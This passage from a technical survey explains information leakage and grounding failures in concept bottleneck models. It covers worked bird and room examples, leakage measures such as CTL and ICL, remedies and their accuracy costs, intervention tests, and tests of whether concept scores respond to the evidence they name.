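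An auditor can apply Debot and Marra's test directly by generating text as usual, recomputing each choice with the remainder fixed at its average, and counting how many of the chosen tokens change. Repeating this with the unnamed concepts fixed as well would show how often the named concepts are enough to produce the same token. The results are best reported separately for different kinds of token, because words such as "the" and "of" are common and often easy to predict. Even if 90% of the tokens stayed the same, most of the names, numbers and verdicts that a user wanted explained could change.

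## Checking for hidden information in the concept scores

A side channel consists of extra numbers that the display leaves out. Hidden information can also reach the predictor through the displayed scores, because a score between 0 and 1 can take many more values than "present" and "absent".

Imagine a model that distinguishes two equally common bird species, A and B, using one concept, "black wing". Half the birds of each species have black wings, so the concept is useless for the task. The encoder nevertheless gives black-winged birds a score of 0.9 if they belong to species A and 0.8 if they belong to species B. Birds without black wings all get 0.1. The predictor computes

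$$s = 100 \cdot \text{black wing} - 85$$

and answers "A" when $s$ is positive. A score of 0.9 gives $s = 5$, or a 99.3% probability of A. A score of 0.8 gives $s = -5$, or 0.7%.

A user would read both scores as "black wing present", but the two birds get opposite answers. Concept accuracy is perfect, since every score lies on the correct side of 0.5. The model classifies 75% of the birds correctly, whereas someone who knew only the true wing colour could get at most 50% right, and the extra 25 points come from leakage. The bypass gap would be zero here because the displayed score contains everything the predictor uses. However, rounding the scores first, as Saralajew and colleagues did on CUB, would reveal the leakage.

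### How researchers found the problem

In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that concept scores can leak information about a task even when the true concept labels contain none. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were absent from every remaining image, so the true labels could do no better than a 50% guess at whether a digit was odd or even. The researchers froze the encoder, which had been trained without reference to this task, and fitted a small neural network to its scores. The network was right 69% of the time. It had learned to use variation in the scores, which still depended on where each image lay relative to the others.

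Leakage was much stronger when they trained both parts jointly and left out a concept the task required. In this synthetic task, the correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had only two of them. Those two determine the answer only when they agree, so the best possible accuracy from them is 75%. The model exceeded 90% unless the concept penalty was large. Each of its two scores partly predicted the missing concept.

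Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same effect on the knee x-rays. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts and compared each with a predictor that received that concept's true value. The predictors with true values had grade errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts, so the single score must have carried much more information than the sign it was named after. Independent models had errors close to those of the predictors with true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only kind that works as intended. They considered sequential models close as well, but these had lower errors than the predictors with true values for nine of the ten concepts, by up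 to 0.09. That fits Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that leakage doesn't require joint training.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, described how an encoder could distinguish cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail", which both animals have. It could score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs, and the predictor could then tell them apart just by comparing the two scores. One of their jointly trained CUB models got all 112 concepts right in 0.1% of the photographs but named the correct species in 82.1%. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a remedy called Monte Carlo dropout, which obtains the soft scores by running the encoder several times with random units switched off.

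### Why concept training does not create a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, traced leakage to the training objective. The concept penalty rewards a score for predicting its concept but does not remove other information from the score. In the worst case, a score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

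The argument is easier to state with two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(y)$ measures the uncertainty about $y$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. The mutual information $I(a; y)$ is the amount by which learning $a$ reduces that uncertainty on average. Concept training raises $I(\hat{c}_j; c_j)$, the information that score $j$ carries about concept $j$. A true bottleneck also requires

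$$I(\hat{c}_j; x \mid c_j) = 0,$$

meaning that once the true value of the concept is known, the score contains no further information about the input $x$. The "black wing" score meets the first aim perfectly but violates this condition.

Almudévar and colleagues propose the *minimal concept bottleneck model* to reduce hidden information in the concept scores. For a yes-or-no concept, they set a target of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and penalise the squared distance between the score and its target. A setting $\gamma$ controls the strength of this penalty, which pulls the scores for all black-winged birds towards 3, whatever their species. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, which obscures small differences.

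To test this, they withheld some known properties of the images from the concept set. Knowing the true concepts still leaves some uncertainty about those properties, and they measured how much of it the scores removed. One dataset, MPI3D, has pictures of a robot arm holding an object. The task was to name the object's shape, the concepts were other properties such as colour, and the withheld property was the arm's horizontal position. For CUB, they withheld 15 groups of attributes. All figures are percentages.

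| Model | Hidden information, robot arm | Correct shape | Hidden information, birds | Correct species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1 | 99.9 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Concept Embedding Model | 43.2 | 100.0 | 3.9 | 77.5 |
| Minimal, low $\gamma$ | 10.7 | 92.7 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Minimal, medium $\gamma$ | 6.7 | 46.0 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| Minimal, high $\gamma$ | 0.0 | 24.9 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

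The concepts contain little information about an object's shape, yet the ordinary bottleneck model predicted the shape correctly 99.9% of the time. With a strict bottleneck, accuracy fell to 24.9%, though every model on this dataset predicted all the concepts perfectly. Almudévar and colleagues don't consider this drop a defect, because the ordinary model's extra accuracy came from information outside the concepts. On the bird dataset, the medium setting removed about a quarter of the measured hidden information without reducing species accuracy.

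Standard models also kept information that was useless for the task. The bottleneck model's scores removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about the arm's vertical position, which was unrelated to the answer. The minimal models' scores removed none at any setting. Some leakage therefore remains because training never removes it, even without pressure to improve the output.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues (2025) proposed two leakage scores that later papers have adopted. The *concepts-task leakage* score, or CTL, compares how much a concept's score and its true value reveal about the output:

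$$\text{CTL}_j = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_j; y) - I(c_j; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

For the bird example, species is a fair coin, so $H(y) = 1$ bit. The true wing colour is independent of species, so $I(c_j; y) = 0$. The score reveals the species completely for the half of birds that have black wings, and not at all for the rest, so

$$I(\hat{c}_j; y) = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0 = 0.5 \text{ bits}, \qquad \text{CTL}_j = \frac{0.5 - 0}{1} = 0.5.$$

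The *interconcept leakage* score, or ICL, applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. It measures how much more two scores reveal about each other than the true concepts do. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives it, for concepts $j$ and $\ell$, as

$$\text{ICL}_{j\ell} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ I(\hat{c}_j; \hat{c}_\ell) - I(c_j; c_\ell)\big)}{\sqrt{H(\hat{c}_j)\, H(\hat{c}_\ell)}}.$$

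If "sofa" and "bed" are unrelated in the data but the "sofa" score is lower whenever there is a bed, the ICL for this pair will be above zero. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts.

Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy on both the concepts and the output. On one dataset, the two models in a pair had intervention scores of 0.000 and 0.674, so they responded very differently when the researchers corrected their concepts. A designer could not have seen this difference from the accuracies alone. Across models, CTL and ICL correlated strongly with performance under interventions, so they can help predict how well a model will respond before anyone corrects its concepts.

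In practice, nobody has labels for the properties a designer left out, so Almudévar and colleagues looked for a similar way to estimate the hidden information in their own tests without those labels. They used an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, which checks whether the scores are more closely related to each other than the true concepts are. Its rank correlation with the hidden information ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 across five datasets.

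A low leakage score doesn't show that the concepts explain the output. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score (CTL) of 0.052 for a plain bottleneck model, 0.098 for a Concept Embedding Model and 0.108 for a probabilistic one, each from a single training run. An energy-based model, which scores how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together, had a CTL of only 0.002. But it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so it can do so without extra information in the concept scores.

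CTL and ICL can also miss information that the encoder splits between two scores. Suppose birds with black wings and red beaks score 0.8 or 0.9 on each concept, and the two scores are always equal for species A and always different for species B. If the encoder uses the two possible pairs of scores for each species equally often, either score alone gives no information about the species or the other score. CTL and ICL are therefore both zero, but a small network that receives both scores can identify every bird's species.

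Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, proposed a measure that catches this case because it considers all scores together:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c).$$

To estimate leakage, a designer trains one classifier to predict the output from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the model's scores. The estimate is how much more log-probability the second classifier gives to the correct answers than the first. Makonnen and colleagues tested this measure on synthetic data with 30 controlled levels of leakage. The estimates generally rose and fell with the true level, but how reliably depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, worked best. Some estimates were negative, though true leakage cannot be, so a small value may just be noise.

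Three other tests need no estimates of mutual information:

- *Compare with the best possible accuracy.* *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model has beyond that of an ideal predictor using the true concepts. In the bird example, this is 75% − 50% = 25 points.
- *Use only the irrelevant concepts.* *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks concepts from least to most correlated with the output. It fits one linear classifier to the true values of the first few concepts and another to the model's scores for them, repeats this with more and more concepts, and averages the gaps. Concepts unrelated to the output should not predict it well.
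- *Shuffle the concept labels.* Park retrains the whole model after assigning each image the concept labels of another image. The labels then contain no information about the image or its class, so if the model still classifies well, its concept layer must be passing on something else.

Park's tests found no sign of leakage in the latent class model but strong leakage in Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free model, whose predictor uses class information contained in the continuous scores.

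### Four causes

Parisini and colleagues identified four causes of leakage: weak concept supervision, missing concepts, overly expressive concept representations and a misspecified predictor, meaning one whose form doesn't suit the task.

Concept supervision is weak when joint training gives the concept penalty a small weight. The encoder can then distort a score to improve the output, because the distortion adds little to the training loss. In Havasi and colleagues' CUB models, lowering the weight $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 reduced the share of photographs with every concept correct from 47.7% to 0.1% and raised species accuracy from 75.4% to 82.1%.

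When concepts are missing, the encoder can improve the prediction by hiding extra information in the concept scores, as in the tests with two of three concepts and with one of the ten knee concepts. More expressive representations can hold more of this information. A Concept Embedding Model uses a whole vector for each concept, and its CTL in *Measuring What Matters* was nearly twice that of the plain bottleneck model. In Almudévar and colleagues' tests, it usually held at least as much hidden information as the plain model, though not on every dataset.

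The remaining cause of leakage is using a linear predictor on a task that requires a non-linear one. It is easy to overlook because people may choose a linear predictor to make the model more interpretable. When Parisini and colleagues tested this mismatch, leakage increased in seven of the nine model classes they compared.

### When the predictor is too simple

The task of finding rooms with a bed or a sofa, but not both, shows how this happens. With hard scores, a linear predictor gets at most three of the four cases right. With soft scores and joint training, it can get all four right, because the encoder can adjust the scores to make up for what the predictor can't compute. Suppose the predictor is

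$$s = 50 \cdot \text{bed} + 50 \cdot \text{sofa} - 65$$

and answers "single-purpose" when $s$ is positive. The encoder could learn these scores:

| Room contains | Bed score | Sofa score | $s$ | Answer | $s$ with true values | Answer with true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 | −65 | no | −65 | no |
| Bed only | 1.0 | 0.4 | +5 | yes | −15 | no (wrong) |
| Sofa only | 0.4 | 1.0 | +5 | yes | −15 | no (wrong) |
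| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | −5 | no | +35 | yes (wrong) |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so both the concept accuracy and the output accuracy are 100%. The predictor is an easy-to-follow sum of two terms, but its positive weights misleadingly suggest that a bed always counts in favour of "single-purpose". A bed counts against it when there is already a sofa, and the encoder handles that exception by lowering both scores to 0.6. A user would probably take 0.6 to mean that the encoder was unsure about the furniture.

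Nobody can inspect the non-linear part of the decision now that it has moved from the predictor into the encoder. A two-level decision tree would have looked more complicated, but the scores would have kept their plain meaning. Rudin argues that meaningful features make complicated predictors unnecessary. That holds only while the features stay meaningful, and joint training with too simple a predictor can change what they mean.

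This may explain why interventions helped Koh and colleagues' knee model less when its predictor was linear. If the grade depends on combinations of signs, the encoder may have had to build those combinations into the scores, and correcting the scores would then have removed them.

The room example also shows why one leakage measure isn't enough. If the four cases are equally common, neither concept alone helps predict the answer, but each score alone determines it, so CTL is 1. Each score also determines the other, so ICL is 1. However, the true concepts together determine the answer, so the scores add no information about it, and both Makonnen and colleagues' measure and the comparison with the best possible accuracy are zero. These two measures detect information that the concept set lacks, while CTL and ICL can also detect information that has moved from one concept's score to another's.

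A designer can check whether a linear predictor is misspecified by training it and a flexible predictor, such as a tree or a small network, on the true concept labels. If the flexible predictor is clearly more accurate on test data, the task is non-linear in the concepts, and joint training with a linear predictor is likely to cause leakage.

### Using interventions as a test

The last two columns of the room table show that accuracy falls from 100% to 25% when a person corrects every score to its true value. In the bird example, setting "black wing" to 1 for all black-winged birds gives $s = 15$, so the model classifies them all as species A, and its overall accuracy drops from 75% to 50%. In both examples, the correction removes the hidden information that the predictor relied on.

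Havasi and colleagues saw this in trained models. They corrected concepts one group at a time, both on CUB and in a hospital task with 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Soft models with sequential or joint training got worse as concepts were corrected, and still gave wrong outputs after all of them were corrected. Soft models with independent training improved, as did hard models. Both concept sets were complete, so a suitable predictor could have computed the output from the true concepts.

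If correcting all the concepts makes the output worse, this is strong evidence of leakage, but a designer should first rule out a badly chosen replacement value. This check matters most for models that use logits, where the replacement is only a stand-in. Almudévar and colleagues show that the standard method of turning a concept's value back into a logit breaks the rules of probability, because it ignores how the logits are distributed. Refitting the predictor on the true concepts can distinguish leakage from a bad replacement value. If a refitted predictor of the same form matches the original model's accuracy, the problem may only have been the scale of the replacement values. If it can't, the original scores supplied information that the true values don't contain.

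Correcting only some concepts is a less reliable test because it can make predictions worse even without leakage. Suppose a predictor computes $2 \cdot \text{sofa} - 2 \cdot \text{bed} + 0.2$ and predicts "living room" if the result is positive. A dim photograph of a living room shows both a sofa and a sofa bed, and the encoder scores each concept 0.6. The errors cancel, so the result is 0.2 and the prediction is correct. If a user raises only "bed" to 1, the result falls to −0.6 and the prediction changes to "bedroom". Raising "sofa" to 1 as well restores the result to 0.2 and the prediction to "living room".

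People who use such a model will usually correct only a few concepts, so this kind of harm matters whatever its cause. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the model's average output error after the correction and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ is its error before. They studied models with a side channel and found more harm when the concept set was less complete. Training a model to do well after someone corrects all its concepts reduced the harm from full corrections, but did not reliably prevent harm from partial ones. They therefore added a penalty for every step at which correcting one more concept increases the error. Using both training terms made partial harm much rarer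 and smaller, without reducing concept or output accuracy.

These results also show why a successful intervention doesn't rule out leakage. A flexible predictor can respond correctly to exact values of 0 and 1 and still use the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 when nobody intervenes. Training that sometimes replaces the scores with their true values, as in the Concept Embedding Model, encourages this behaviour because it trains the predictor to handle both kinds of input. On CUB, the complete list of class-level concepts also nearly identifies the species by itself, so a model can do very well after full correction even if its own scores carried a lot of hidden information.

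### What the remedies cost

Designers usually choose among three remedies: hard scores, independent training and stronger concept supervision. Havasi and colleagues compared them on CUB. The first column of numbers gives the percentage of photographs in which the model got all 112 concepts right, a much stricter measure than average concept accuracy.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
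|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 1$ | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Soft, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4 | 81.7 |

*Hard scores* erase the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 before the predictor can use it. Havasi and colleagues' hard models draw many sets of zeros and ones according to the concept probabilities and average the predictor's outputs over them. Their autoregressive version predicts the concepts one after another, each based on the earlier ones, so it can learn, for example, that an animal with scales is unlikely to have fur. This version almost matched the most accurate soft model on CUB and slightly exceeded all the soft models on the hospital task.

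The CUB results probably overstate how well hard scores perform. The hard models used a two-layer network as the predictor, while the soft models used a linear one. CUB's class-level labels also favor a model that predicts concepts from one another. The autoregressive model is also slower to train. At the reported times per epoch, it took about five times as long as a soft model on CUB and seven times as long on the hospital data.

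On other tasks, hard models can lose much more accuracy. Using *CBM-Bench*, a suite of tests for these models, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found that soft scores leak more than hard ones, but that hard models are often less accurate and difficult to train. On Almudévar and colleagues' robot-arm images, an autoregressive hard model named only 24.2% of the shapes correctly, compared with 99.9% for a soft model, because the concepts alone weren't enough to identify them.

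Hard scores can still leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues gave digit images meaningless yes-or-no labels based on random dividing lines through the data. The more of these labels a predictor received, the better it could tell odd digits from even ones, because each label carries a little information about where an image lies. With a long list of concepts, hard scores therefore limit leakage but do not guarantee that the concepts explain the output.

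*Independent training* prevents the predictor from learning any code the encoder might use, because the predictor trains only on true concept labels. In the bird example, these labels have no relation to species, so the predictor would learn a weight of about zero for "black wing" and accuracy would fall to 50%. In the room example, a linear predictor would fail, so the designer would see that it is too simple. Independent training takes no extra computing time, but it gave the lowest species accuracy in the table. Part of that loss occurs because the predictor learns from exact zeros and ones but has to work with uncertain scores in use, which is a separate problem from leakage.

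*Stronger concept supervision* is the easiest change, because the designer only has to raise $\lambda$. *CBM-Bench* also found that aiming for higher concept accuracy can reduce leakage. But as $\lambda$ grows, joint training approaches sequential training, which can still leak.

In the bird example, the usual concept penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true value. Scoring a black-winged bird at 0.8 instead of 0.9 adds 0.12 to this penalty. Scoring it at 0.89 adds only 0.01, and a predictor with a weight of 1,000 and a constant of −895 would separate 0.89 from 0.9 as well as before. A stronger penalty can therefore make the differences between scores smaller without removing them. Limiting the size of the weights or adding noise to the scores makes small differences harder to use.

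A direct penalty on extra information, as in the minimal model, avoids this problem, but the designer has to choose its strength. Reports differ on how the penalty affects accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues argue that accuracy must fall if the concepts lack information the task requires. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a similar penalty reduced leakage and raised both concept and class accuracy, even after many concepts were removed. The two results may be compatible, because the second paper measures leakage with impurity scores, which check how much the concept scores reveal about other concepts. A model could do well on that measure and still carry information about the class that no listed concept describes.

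Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless and worth keeping, but a designer who presents the scores as the full reason for an output can't rely on that argument. That designer's safest starting point is a predictor flexible enough for the task, trained independently on the true concepts. If a jointly trained soft model is much more accurate, the difference is a rough estimate of how much it gains from information outside the named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend treating a similar gap, between soft and hard scores, as a sign that the concepts need work. In one of their examples, experts could split a concept that predicted the output poorly into sub-concepts that predicted it well.

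## Checking that a concept score responds to the evidence it names

A model can mislead users even if it predicts only from its concept scores, through a predictor that anyone can follow. Suppose a leaf hides a bird's beak in a photograph, but the model displays "curved beak: 1" because its encoder recognised the species from the plumage and birds of that species have curved beaks. The score is correct, and the predictor uses it correctly. But a user would conclude that the beak helped the model identify the species, when the model inferred the beak's shape from the species.

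A score is *grounded* if it responds to the evidence in the input that its name refers to. If a score isn't grounded, a user's corrections to it also become unreliable. If the predictor was trained on the encoder's own scores, it learned to treat "curved beak" as evidence about the whole species. It then treats a user's correction the same way, even though the user changed the score based on the beak alone.

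### What the bird labels reward

Saralajew and colleagues tested grounding in the same audit of CUB that measured the bypass gap, starting with the labels. Counting only the labels that workers marked as definite raised the agreement between class-level and image-level labels from 82% to just 84%, so hesitant labelling explains little of the mismatch. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the class-level label marks as absent, and in the rest, the worker didn't see a concept that it marks as present.

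Standard bottleneck and embedding models match about 95% of the class-level labels but only about 81% of the image-level labels. Their training rewarded predicting what is typical of the species, so they learned to do that.

The workers' labels support a species accuracy of 37.5%, while published concept models often exceed 70%. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the middle of a plausible range, not as a limit, because the labels are noisy and leave out fine visual detail. Still, the difference is large enough to raise the question of what else the scores respond to.

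### Limiting what the encoder can see

The researchers built encoders whose features each depend on one small square of a 224 × 224-pixel photograph. For every concept, the encoder compares each square with a learned concept vector and uses the highest similarity as the score. They trained these encoders on class-level concept labels alone, froze the scores, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from them.

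| What each feature can depend on | Concepts right | Species right, from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the species information in the first encoder's scores therefore disappears when each score has to come from one small patch. Some of that information probably shouldn't have been there, such as the bird's overall appearance affecting the score for its beak. But some legitimate information is lost too, because a wing pattern doesn't fit into 9 × 9 pixels. At that size, the encoder's concept accuracy is hardly better than always answering "absent". Since a species' full list of class-level concepts nearly identifies it, any drop in concept accuracy also makes the species harder to recover.

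Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that changing the encoder may alter more than the patch size, and that they didn't test every combination of settings. They read the results as evidence of where species information enters the scores, not as an exact measure of each cause's contribution. They also note that 42.8% is close to the 37.5% that the workers' labels support, but the comparison is loose because the encoder learned from class-level labels. With image-level labels, the same design gave 25.2%.

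Training on the species as well as the concepts made the concept scores more informative about the species but less accurate. For the encoder with 33-pixel patches, recoverable species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, and concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

A separate experiment found another way for one property of a photograph to affect many concepts at once. In an ordinary bottleneck model, each score is the product of three numbers:

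$$s_i = \|w_i\| \cdot \|h\| \cdot \cos\theta_i,$$

where $h$ is the photograph's feature vector, $w_i$ is the concept's weight vector, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. The angle measures how well the photograph matches the concept, but the two lengths explained 99.7% of the variation in the scores. A photograph with a long feature vector tends to push many concepts to extreme values together. When the researchers fixed both lengths, concept accuracy hardly changed (82.8% to 81.6%), but species accuracy collapsed from 39.8% to 3.4%.

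### The head as a stand-in for the rest of the bird

The patch-based encoder takes each score from a single patch, so a reader can see exactly where the score came from. CUB marks the position of parts such as the beak, belly and tail in every photograph. Saralajew and colleagues counted how often the chosen patch lay within about 34 pixels of the part the concept describes. They included only cases in which the part was visible and the encoder had correctly reported the concept as present.

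| Part that the concept describes | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained on class-level labels, the encoder mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head. Any part that identifies the species can be used to predict all of that species' class-level labels, and the head identifies the species best. Small patches limit where the evidence for a score can come from, but the labels determine which patch the encoder learns to use.

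Image-level labels reduced the problem but did not solve it. A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a white throat and a white belly, and measured how often the patch lay closer to the right part. This happened 51.9% of the time for the encoder with class-level labels and 56.9% for the one with image-level labels, compared with 50% expected by chance.

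### Hiding the named part

Most encoders don't show which patch a score came from, but anyone can hide a part of the image and see whether the score falls. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept names and compared the effect with blurring a random region or an unrelated part. Blurring the named part lowered the patch-based model's score by an average of 0.437, on a scale from −1 to 1. This drop was 0.355 larger than for a random region, but only 0.153 larger than for an unrelated part.

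Blurring the named part barely changed the Concept Embedding Model's score for it. The score fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.017 more than when a random region was blurred and 0.003 more than when an unrelated part was blurred. The same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, probably because the loss of evidence affected the prediction through the concept embeddings. A user who compared the explanations before and after the blurring would see almost the same score for the hidden part but a different species.

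Class-level labels help explain the small drop, since they don't change when a part is out of sight. Some predictions may also have changed because of the blur itself rather than because the part was hidden. Counting how often an equally large blur elsewhere in the image changes the predicted species would show how many.

Saralajew and colleagues note other limits on their conclusions. The two models use different encoders, image crops and score scales, so each score drop is comparable only with the control drops for the same model. All the results come from 112 concepts in one dataset. The researchers didn't correct any scores, so the audit shows that a condition for meaningful corrections fails but doesn't measure how much harm the corrections do.

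### Tests of locality

Earlier experiments found similar behaviour in other models. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the part of the input that is enough to determine the concept. A change outside that region shouldn't affect the concept's score, and the paper tests this with three kinds of change.

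*Masking* covers a region with black. On CUB, covering the named part changed a plain bottleneck model's score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. For a Concept Embedding Model, the changes were 0.035 and 0.034, very close to the later audit's 0.034 for blurring. The models did somewhat better on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. Covering the named object changed the plain model's score by 0.144, compared with 0.095 for another object, but even 0.144 is a small change when the named object is completely hidden.

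*Comparing real inputs* uses pairs of images that share the true value of one concept but differ in other concepts. It measures the largest difference between the concept's scores in such a pair. This difference fell when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 on artificial images of shapes and 0.14 on the photographs.

*Adversarial changes* are pixel changes that a program chooses to move the score as far as possible. Raman and colleagues applied them to the artificial images, which contain a triangle or a square at each of several fixed positions. The shapes are independent of each other, so looking at the wrong position doesn't help the encoder identify a shape. All the encoders identified every shape correctly, but in those with seven layers, changes elsewhere in the image could move a shape's score by more than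 0.9. Depth affected this figure more than the number of parameters or the area each feature could depend on. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on adversarial examples did not bring it below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

A seven-layer encoder had the worst possible adversarial result, 1.0, but did well under masking. Covering the shape the concept names changed the score by 0.500, while covering another shape changed it by 0.052. Masking is the more relevant test for explanations of ordinary images, because nobody has tuned those images to fool the encoder. The adversarial test matters if someone might alter images for that purpose.

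Raman and colleagues also prove that correlated concepts let an encoder do well without the right evidence. Suppose $s$ other concepts each have a value that predicts the target concept with an error of at most $\alpha$, and each takes that value with probability at least $\beta$. An encoder that ignores the target's own evidence can then have an error of at most

$$\alpha + (1 - \beta)^s.$$

The second term is the chance that none of these values occurs, assuming they occur independently. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.3$ and ten such concepts, the bound is about 8%. Therefore, high concept accuracy on correlated data is weak evidence of grounding, and photographs with unusual combinations, such as a spoon without a bowl, are especially useful for training and testing.

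### Why random concepts can work

All these models except the label-free one learned from human concept labels. A post hoc concept bottleneck model usually has no such labels for its own task. Its designer freezes a trained network, fits a linear map from the network's internal features to concept scores, and trains a predictor on those scores. The concept labels come from a different dataset or from a model trained on images and text.

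In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the fitted concept directions with random ones. As they added more random directions, accuracy approached that of the original network without a bottleneck. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, post hoc models with real concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random directions. The predictor was a single linear layer with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights.

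A network with two features shows why. Suppose its score for some class is $3a_1 + a_2$, and someone defines two arbitrary "concepts":

$$\text{red wing} = a_1 + a_2, \qquad \text{curved beak} = a_1 - a_2.$$

Then $2 \cdot \text{red wing} + 1 \cdot \text{curved beak} = 3a_1 + a_2$, which is the original score. The new predictor is a readable sum with two weights and is as accurate as the network, but neither concept name means anything.

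In general, let $a$ be the vector of the network's $d$ features, $W$ the weights that turn it into class scores, and $P$ a matrix of $K$ random directions, so that the concept scores are $c = Pa$. If $K \ge d$, random directions determine $a$ completely, with probability 1. A matrix $P^{+}$ then exists for which $P^{+}P$ changes nothing, and

$$W a = W P^{+} P a = (W P^{+})\, c.$$

A linear predictor with the weights $WP^{+}$ therefore gives the same class scores as the original network for every input. Fewer directions are enough if the features vary together. If all the feature vectors lie in a flat subspace with $m$ dimensions, $m$ random directions preserve all their information. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that something similar holds approximately for curved surfaces if the predictor is flexible enough.

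This also explains the finding in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that random strings can replace the concepts with almost no loss of accuracy. A post hoc model's accuracy is evidence for its concepts only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of a model using the same number of random directions.

### Concept labels from other data or other models

The researchers then measured the concepts directly, using artificial images of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They trained post hoc models with concept labels from several sources and gave the resulting scores to two predictors. One was trained on the scores, and the other was the correct rule for computing the object's class from its true concepts. Guessing among the 36 classes would be right 3% of the time.

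| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right | Learned predictor right | Correct rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, a quarter flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned predictor is nearly perfect in every row because it adapts to whatever the scores mean. The correct rule works only if each score measures the concept it is named after. Concept accuracy can be misleading. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a text description, often failed to find these concepts, but most concepts are absent from any one image, so a detector that rarely finds anything is still right about most of them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation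 Models the Answer?* avoids this problem by measuring how often an image with the concept gets a higher score than an image without it. Always answering "absent" gives 50% on this measure, however rare the concept is.

The row with flipped labels shows that errors don't always matter. If a quarter of the labels for "striped" are wrong at random, striped objects still have the label 75% of the time and others 25%, so the encoder can learn the difference. Systematic errors are worse. If a labelling model reports a boat wherever it finds water, the encoder learns to detect water and calls it "boat". Schmalwasser and colleagues express the condition for harmless errors as

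$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}_k(x) - c_k(x))\, a_j(x)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every concept } k \text{ and feature } j,$$

where $\tilde{c}_k$ is the supplied label and $c_k$ the true one. In words, the errors must not depend on anything the network's features can detect.

One proposed way to rank labelling models is by the average correlation between errors and features. The correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Grounding DINO ranks best, even though the correct rule did worst with its concepts. The correlation alone is therefore a poor guide, and computing it requires true labels.

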